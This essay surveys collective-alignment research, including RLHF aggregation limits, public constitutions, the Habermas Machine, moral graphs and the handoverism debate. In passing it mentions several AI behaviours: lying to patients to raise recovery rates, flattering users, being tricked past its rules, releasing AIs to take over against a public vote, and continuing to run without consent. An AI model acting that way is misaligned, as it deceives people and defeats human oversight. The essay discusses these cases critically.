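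Better analysis of the same choices can't solve this problem in general, because the choices don't record how strongly each rater prefers a reply. Suppose half of the raters prefer reply A by 3 points and the other half prefer reply B by 1 point. A is better on average. If the first half instead prefer A by 1 point and the other half prefer B by 3, B is better. The raters split evenly in both cases, so the data are identical.

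RLHF does better when people's disagreements are like random noise that affects every reply equally, because its scores then rank the replies in the same order as the averages would. The two rankings can differ when people disagree much more strongly about some replies than about others.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the program to give each reply a range of scores, which is wide when raters disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Given prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary scoring program scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Using the bottom of each reply's range instead reduced this to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness. Yudkowsky similarly wanted an AI to be cautious when an extrapolation was spread out or muddled. But the raters were following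 different instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles a real conflict of values.

### How far the result can fall short

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how bad the results of training on comparisons can get. They define a method's distortion as the best average welfare any chatbot could provide, divided by the average the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people get half the average welfare they could have had. This measure puts everyone's welfare on a common scale from 0 to 1, so it assumes an answer to the problem of comparing one person's gains with another's.

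The results depend on a number, β, which describes how reliably people pick the reply they value more. If β is 5, someone choosing between a reply worth 1 and a reply worth 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If the replies are worth 0.1 and 0, she does so only 62% of the time. When each person makes just one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ) / (1 − e⁻ᵝ),

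which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

To see why, suppose that 20% of people value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special reply at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special reply has an average value of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for any other. The first group picks it 99% of the time, and the second group picks it 38% of the time because they only slightly prefer the others. The special reply therefore wins about 50% of its comparisons (0.20 × 99% + 0.80 × 38%). The other replies also win half of theirs, so the special one can't be identified from the data.

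RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Companies usually keep a trained chatbot fairly close to the original model, and under that constraint RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two replies in each pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback always achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat in a vote among the raters. Gölz and colleagues designed their examples to be as difficult as possible, so typical results may be far better.

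A chatbot can often avoid the conflict by giving different people different replies, just as CEV would let people choose their own pizza toppings. That doesn't help with rules that affect everyone, such as whether the chatbot should assist someone who might hurt a third person. Several research groups have tried asking the public directly about such rules.

### A constitution from the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project announced the first of these experiments in October 2023. It builds on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible replies using written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and developers use its choices to train a chatbot. Anthropic's staff had put together the existing list of principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they replaced that list with one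 from the public.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who, as a group, matched the population by age, gender, income and region. All had at least heard of generative AI. The participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

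Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 90% of each group agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 99% of one group agree but only half of the other, it is about 0.5. The cut-off was 0.723, so the public list would include the first statement but not the second, even if most participants agreed with it. This is close to CEV's rule of acting only where people's wishes agree, but the researchers chose the cut-off to give the public list as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own.

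The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two chatbots that differed only in which list they used. The chatbots did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other chatbot refused to answer.

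*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority that forms one of the two groups, but not one spread across both. If 5% of each group strongly oppose a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores about 0.9 and easily qualifies.

The constitution excludes statements that lacked enough support in both groups, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. But a chatbot still has to answer questions in which liberty and welfare conflict. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, and acknowledged that handling them properly would need much more human input. They also had no direct way to measure whether the chatbot obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted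 that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle.

The experiment approximated the agreement part of CEV. It did little to inform people or help them reflect, since they voted on statements without hearing from experts or discussing the statements.

### The Habermas Machine

A team at Google DeepMind tried to help people move towards agreement. Their Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. Each discussion of a question took about 15 minutes:

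1. Everyone writes a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The machine combines these rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the leading drafts.
3. People rank the drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The machine produces revised statements, and people rank those too.

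In one test, a sixth person in each group acted as mediator, with training and the promise of a bonus for writing statements the others liked. Participants preferred the machine's statements to the mediators' 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than an experienced negotiator.

The discussions also changed some people's opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 has a gap of 60 points. The gap grew by about 8 points on average, roughly what would happen if four people in every hundred switched to the majority side. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Among 372 other people who only read and rated one another's opinions, the gap didn't grow.

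The machine gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. Minority members made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had 29% of the influence on the first statements and about 36% after the criticisms. Even so, people moved towards the majority view more often than away from it.

A representative sample of 200 people from the British population then used the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly, over three weekly sessions in spring 2023. All the groups discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. There was weaker evidence that support rose for encouraging national pride, a higher minimum wage and reaching net zero, and opinions on Brexit didn't change.

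The second language model extrapolates only very slightly: it predicts from a paragraph what its writer would approve of, but not what she would approve of if she were better informed. The discussions are a brief version of Yudkowsky's clause about growing up farther together, although the participants never talk to one another directly. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic discussion depends on.

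The machine doesn't check facts, and the assembly had no expert witnesses. If everyone in a group believes something false, the group statement may repeat it.

### Asking which value is wiser

The third experiment came from the Meaning Alignment Institute. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argued that voting and averaging ignore how people's values improve as they learn. They wanted a method that would find the wisest values rather than the most popular.

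They recruited 500 Americans who matched the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should respond to one of three awkward requests. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then interviewed the participant. If somebody began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked what lay behind it and what they had paid attention to when making similar choices. It summarised the answers on a "values card". One person might want the chatbot to help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to, and another might want it to help her make her own choice without pushing an agenda.

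Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one value to another. Participants read three of these and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser if someone who lives by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value captures what really mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. If most participants agreed that a move made the person wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and about 100 arrows.

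To find the wisest values, the researchers followed arrows from each value to the ones people judged wiser. If people think that value B is wiser than A, and that C is wiser than B, then the arrow from A to B also counts in C's favour. The researchers compare this to hiring by asking everyone for the best candidate they know, then asking those candidates the same question. As more people took part, a value from a woman who had considered having an abortion rose to the top, although nobody had told the system to treat her as an expert. In a simple count of votes, the same value slipped slightly.

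About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and the same proportion thought the graph was fair even if their own value didn't win. The process took a median of 15 minutes.

Moral graphs come closest to the reflective part of CEV, especially the clause about being more the people we wished we were. They partly avoid Yudkowsky's objection to giving wiser people more weight, because participants judge what is wise and the graph ranks values instead of people. But the researchers still defined "wiser."

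The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues admit that its biases could affect the votes. Carlsmith's persuasive novel carries the same risk. Researchers could test for this by showing another group equally persuasive stories about people who move in the opposite direction. If most of that group also saw a gain in wisdom, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than people's values.

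### From small groups to everyone

Each of these experiments involved between 500 and 6,000 people from one country. A later essay on the Habermas Machine, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, suggests expanding the machine's use in layers. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then among the ten groups. People could check the statement at every stage.

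However, combining views in layers can lose those of minorities or even majorities. If each stage adopted its majority view, six people at each of six tables in six groups, or 216 people out of 1,000, could decide the result. The machine is meant to include dissenting views, so it should do better, but a small bias at each stage could still add up. The essay also warns that a statement designed to please thousands of people may be short and bland. Language models may also be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would unintentionally give those people less influence.

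Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, wanted to use such tools to record a "will of humanity" that could guide both governments and AI. They define it as every person's considered judgements about all possible futures. Unlike Yudkowsky, they don't limit it to coherent judgements. They also take no position on the right way to combine the judgements, so even a perfect record would show what Ben and Clara each think about bullfights but not how an AI should act on their views.

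### What kind of agreement people reached

Agreement on wording was the easiest kind to get in these experiments. Hardly anyone could object to the public constitution's principle "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", but it resolves almost no disagreements. People may also endorse a group statement from the Habermas Machine because it describes their disagreement fairly. This can be useful, since people may find it easier to negotiate once they agree on what they disagree about, but an AI couldn't use the statement to decide which side to take.

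There was less agreement on policy. In the main Habermas Machine experiments, people reported no change in their view after about 60% of discussions. Agreement within a group isn't enough for CEV either, because two groups could each become unanimous on opposite sides. What extrapolated people wanted would then depend on whom they had happened to talk to, much as what Hanna wanted depended on which argument she heard last. The virtual assembly is the best test of this, because every group discussed the same questions. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. This is encouraging, but Tessler and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and they measured opinions straight after the discussions, when people may still have felt some pressure to conform.

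According to the same paper, research on citizens' assemblies has found that longer discussions between people also have mixed effects, sometimes making opinions more alike and sometimes driving them apart. Deliberative polls give participants balanced briefings before they talk. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes a 2023 study in which people on Stanford University's platform for these polls rated discussions with an AI moderator as highly as those with a human one. They said, for example, that they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. These ratings measure how much participants valued the discussions, not how far their disagreements narrowed.

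The three experiments barely tested the "knew more" clause because none of them gave participants much new information. However, some of the people who disagreed about prisons may have had different beliefs about whether prison reduces crime.

The evidence on ultimate values is the weakest. Moral graphs come closest to measuring them, and only about 4% of the comparisons between values had no agreed order. But the researchers got this result partly by setting political positions aside. Participants largely agreed on how to treat a frightened girl who asks for advice about abortion, which is an achievement on such a divisive subject. They didn't have to agree on whether abortion should be legal, or on what makes it right or wrong.

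People can sometimes agree on a policy without settling such questions. In the early 2000s, Americans began to argue about the rules for allocating donated kidneys, which favoured patients likely to gain the most years of life. Critics said this was unfair to older people and gave too little weight to urgent need. After 20 years of consultation, patients, doctors and advocates arrived at a formula that weighs ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. They could accept the same formula for different reasons. CEV could work similarly, because it needs people's extrapolated wishes to agree, but not their reasons.

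## Whether AI should aim at humanity's collective wish at all

People wrote the formula that determines who gets a kidney without working out what humanity wants in general. Several recent papers argue that people should direct AI in the same piecemeal way, and that a single collective wish is the wrong goal however carefully anyone extrapolates it. Other writers object to giving so much power to any AI, even a kind one.

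### A standard for each job

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach, which treats people's values as preferences and tries to align an AI with many people by satisfying their combined preferences. They think the problems begin with treating values as preferences, before any preferences are combined.

One problem is that preferences can have gaps. Suppose a student can't choose between medicine and music, and an extra $100 a year for doctors wouldn't settle the matter. Neither career is better for her, but they aren't equal either, because then the extra money would make medicine better. Ranges can represent this better than single numbers. Medicine might be worth anything from 5 to 8 to her, and music anything from 4 to 9, so a small pay rise makes no difference. But Harsanyi's formula requires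 a single number from each person, which she can't provide.

People's behaviour may not reveal their preferences either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that an AI can't rule out absurd explanations of what people do just by favouring simpler ones. If Fred chooses an empty box when the diamond is in another, his choice fits at least three explanations: he wants the diamond but is wrong about where it is, he wants an empty box and is right, or he reliably does the opposite of what would satisfy him.

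Combining preferences adds further problems. The calculation may be too hard to carry out, and people may gain by misreporting what they want. The combined result may not match anyone's idea of welfare, and it can include wishes that nobody ought to satisfy. Raters also often answer a narrower question than the one researchers care about, such as which reply is more polite rather than which one they prefer overall.

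Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. The standards for an AI tutor might forbid it from writing a pupil's essay, however much the pupil wants it to. Many systems would follow different standards, rather than one powerful system serving all of humanity.

A defender of CEV could reply that several of these criticisms apply mainly to current methods. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work from a model of Fred's mind, which could show where Fred believes the diamond is. He also accepted that human minds don't run on utility functions, and CEV doesn't require the AI to choose the student's career for her.

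The more serious difficulty for role-based standards is deciding which one a superintelligence should follow. People have centuries of experience with what makes a good tutor, but none with dividing up galaxies. Negotiators would also have to settle who takes part and what happens if the talks fail, the same questions that caused trouble for parliamentary CEV. Role-based standards suit a world with many limited AIs much better than one in which a single system can overrule the rest.

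### Living together without a shared goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone can add up humanity's wishes, while Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt there is a common goal to find. They reject the idea that a society has a deep objective that everyone's better self would endorse, so that all disagreements are misunderstandings. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 paper and the Habermas Machine study in connection with this idea. They think that people want different things, that no amount of argument will change that, and that societies survive because they have ways of resolving conflicts.

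One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate. Among strangers it consists of norms, which people maintain by approving or disapproving of behaviour in customary ways. Some norms, such as laws, are written down, while others, such as how close to stand to someone while talking, are hard to state exactly. Norms also vary with the setting, so an assistant for writing fantasy games should be able to describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten.

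Leibo and colleagues also think that some older worries about AI are out of date. In 2016, researchers thought it would be hard to specify common sense, such as that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put a stray phone aside for its owner. A language model can already distinguish the two, and someone can tell it to behave as a human cleaner would. It is more likely to fail by departing from this role, for example when a user tricks it into ignoring its rules.

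This weakens one of the original arguments for indirect normativity, that nobody could write human values down for a machine. But an AI that perfectly understands what both Ben and Clara mean still has to decide what to do about the bullfights.

CEV assumes that informed people would agree on enough for the AI to be useful, though not necessarily on everything. Unlike CEV, norms for managing disagreement would still help if people agreed on less than that.

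But norms can also keep bad practices going, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. Slavery was respectable among slave owners. CEV allows that they might have rejected it if they had known more and thought longer, whereas a theory of what a community finds appropriate can only describe how its norms later changed. People can change their norms deliberately, but only if somebody first wants the change.

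Norms also depend on people caring what others think. A man who plays loud music at midnight may stop because his neighbours are cold to him. A superintelligence might not need anyone's goodwill, so its makers would have to build in a concern for disapproval and decide whose disapproval counts.

### Flourishing without a final answer

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also expect people to go on wanting different things, but they want AI to do more than prevent conflict. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which focused on illness and only later studied what makes a life go well. An AI can pass every safety test and still flatter its users or give them quick answers that teach them nothing.

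They want AI to support human flourishing, and they list four families of theories about what that is: pleasure, getting what one wants (including what one would want if better informed), having certain things that are good for everyone, and developing human abilities. They don't choose between these because they expect the ingredients of flourishing to support one another. For example, someone who becomes more patient may finish a difficult project and enjoy having done it.

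Laukkonen and colleagues describe CEV as a forerunner of their approach. Unlike CEV, their approach is concerned with AI that people use now, and it doesn't assume that everyone's flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. Their approach is "polycentric", meaning that many legitimate bodies oversee AI, and users and communities decide for themselves what it should help them achieve.

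A small amount of extrapolation remains. A woman who wants to read more and scroll less could ask her assistant to hold her to it. The assistant would then act on what she wants on reflection instead of what she wants in the moment. Unlike Fred, she asked for this and can cancel it, which makes it much easier to defend than CEV for choices that mainly affect the person making them.

It is less helpful with bullfights, because Ben's community could use its AI to build bullrings while Clara's used its own to get them closed. Laukkonen and colleagues include dispute resolution among the institutions they think AI needs, but whoever resolved this dispute would need a principle for deciding it. Staying out of it wouldn't be neutral. They make a similar point about present systems, which refuse to help build a bomb but may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, although people disagree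 about whether that is wrong.

CEV's supporters could add that they don't need a final answer either, since people could replace Yudkowsky's starting procedure. But that procedure can't do anything unless extrapolated people substantially agree, while positive alignment can begin with one user and her reading habits.

### Requirements that better-informed wishes can't override

All three proposals leave much to people's existing values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think this is dangerous because sincerely held values can ruin societies. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. An AI that adapted to local values might therefore help people arrange bribes. They see such attitudes as a sensible response to corrupt institutions, but fear that such an AI would make those institutions harder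 to change.

Some of their evidence concerns what people see around them more than what they value, since people can say a practice is common and still hate it. In the same survey, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through personal connections. In Europe, 68% of people agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

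Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed "floor" of four requirements, which they compare to a constrained optimisation problem. The AI's objective is competence, meaning it solves the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it can do this. The AI can't trade a little honesty for a lot of competence, and if no acceptable answer exists, it refuses. Once it meets these requirements, it can adapt to people's tastes and to reasonable differences, such as how much weight to give family obligations.

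This differs from maximising good outcomes. Suppose a treatment cures 55% of patients who complete it. If an AI tells 100 patients the true figure, 60 complete the treatment and 33 recover. If it tells them 90%, 75 complete it and about 41 recover. An AI judged only by recoveries would lie. Under the floor, it could choose what to emphasise and when to raise it, but it couldn't give a false figure.

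An AI following CEV might tell a lie that saved eight patients if better-informed people would welcome it. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the lie whatever anyone's extrapolated wishes were. They also point out that CEV's phrases "knew more" and "thought faster" already presuppose accuracy and competence. Researchers can test those qualities today, but nobody can test CEV's output.

Their justification for the floor doesn't fully support this conclusion. They argue that honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. That is a good reason to be honest nearly always, but it doesn't rule out the rare lie that serves everyone's goals better. They also describe the floor as what people aspire to on reflection, which sounds a lot like volition.

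A better reason for a fixed rule against deception is that nobody, including the Last Judge, can check an AI that is allowed to deceive people for their own good. Someone who accepts CEV could therefore still want to require strict honesty, at least while people need to inspect the AI's plans.

Yudkowsky's objection to writing a bill of rights applies here too, because a rule that even better-informed people can't override would preserve any mistake in it. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing each version of the floor and letting researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge it. That is sensible, but somebody would have to decide which challenges succeed.

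The floor may also be too low for some of the cases that worry Kazeev and Phan. They note that parents may legally use physical punishment at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate AI would tell a parent about the harm such punishment does. If the parent still wanted advice on smacking, none of the four requirements clearly rules out giving it. Kazeev and Phan mention separate safety limits on lawful but harmful requests, though these limits must rest on some further judgement about what counts as harm.

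CEV may do better in this case, because extrapolation is meant to close gaps between what people do and what they believe. About 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, according to UNICEF figures that Kazeev and Phan cite, yet only about 30% of adults believe that a child needs physical punishment. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that many parents discipline their children in ways they don't believe in.

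### Handing the future to a benevolent machine

In late 2026 a related argument began over "handoverism", which Williams (2026) defines in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. CEV would also involve an extremely powerful AI, but people's extrapolated wishes would bind it, whereas under handoverism the future could depend on the AI's own view of what is good.

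According to Zhou, Scott Alexander has written that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, we should simply tell it, "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." This advice depends almost entirely on that condition, and people would have to know what benevolence is before they could tell whether a machine had it. CEV is one attempt to define benevolence.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues against total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all beings that can feel. If AIs turn out to be conscious, and can get far more happiness than humans from the same amount of energy, the theory implies that we should give everything to the AIs. Most people would find this kind of benevolence horrifying. The essay doesn't discuss CEV.

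The essay discusses a compromise from a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which such AIs get 99.99% of all resources and humans get the remaining 0.01%. It compares the human share to a terrarium. But if 20 billion galaxies are within reach, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, 0.01% of them is two million galaxies. It is harder to answer the essay's other point, that nobody can control the outcome so precisely and that a utilitarian who had to choose might risk human extinction for the sake of a vast number of happy machines. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in charge, a utilitarian might release AIs that could take over, despite the vote.

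The evidence that this is likely is weak. The essay relies heavily on links between senior staff at AI companies and effective altruism, a movement it describes as aligned with utilitarianism. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It also quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than us.

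As an alternative, the essay favors "Eigenism", which weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to you. This explains why parents put their own children first, but it might equally excuse people who care less about everyone outside their own race because they feel more connected to those within it. The fact that most people reject a conclusion also doesn't show that it is wrong, since slave owners would have rejected impartiality too.

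AI Frontiers and Yudkowsky agree that a few programmers shouldn't impose their own moral theory on everyone. An AI following CEV would replace humans with happy machines only if extrapolated humans wanted that. The AI Frontiers essay suggests that the American government could eventually align AI development with public values, but the government would then need a way to find out what those values are.

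Zhou's objection is more fundamental, because he doesn't trust any single power, whatever its theory. "Nobody has a coherent extrapolated volition that can be outsourced," he writes. He sees every person, group and AI as a coalition of wills struggling for control, and thinks the struggle is often productive. He argues that any permanent peace would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

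The parliament of possible selves already treats a person as a kind of coalition, so inner conflict alone doesn't defeat CEV. CEV's supporters could also say that the present struggle has permanent losers too, including everyone who dies of a disease that a superintelligence could cure. And if most people would agree with Zhou after thinking it over, the AI should shut itself down.

Zhou's remaining objection is to having the decision "outsourced". Even if an AI could predict exactly what he would decide, he would want to decide for himself. CEV can count his objection, but if most extrapolated people disagreed with him, the AI would keep running without his consent, which he has already refused.

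### What people at the AI companies say

Few people at the leading companies defend a handover in public. In November 2026, Axios reported that executives at other companies were criticising Anthropic, many of whose staff reportedly thought people should leave some decisions to a superintelligence. Amodei rejected the accusation. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to an exception was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which Zhou quotes as describing a "utopia ruled by God in a box", though Mowshowitz doubts that the slide had full corporate approval. Williams doesn't believe Amodei's denial and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

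Private opinion may be different. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), a man who works at one of the big AI companies says that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI isn't his preferred outcome, but that he can't see any other once superintelligence exists. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Someone who expects a handover doesn't necessarily want one, though, and the man Teslo quotes seems resigned to it.

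Mowshowitz thinks the companies have rejected handover without finding an alternative. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, wants people to keep control by monitoring AIs and using well-behaved ones to hold back the others. But this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz considers only one alternative no worse than a handover, which is not to build superintelligence.

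People could also give up control without deciding to. Mowshowitz points out that he already lets an AI make some decisions whenever it writes code for him. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" observes that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but organisations have prospered by turning more of their operations over to machines. A company that hands over one task at a time never has to say what it would want a superintelligence to do with all of them. Designers using CEV would at least have to answer that question before giving the AI any power.
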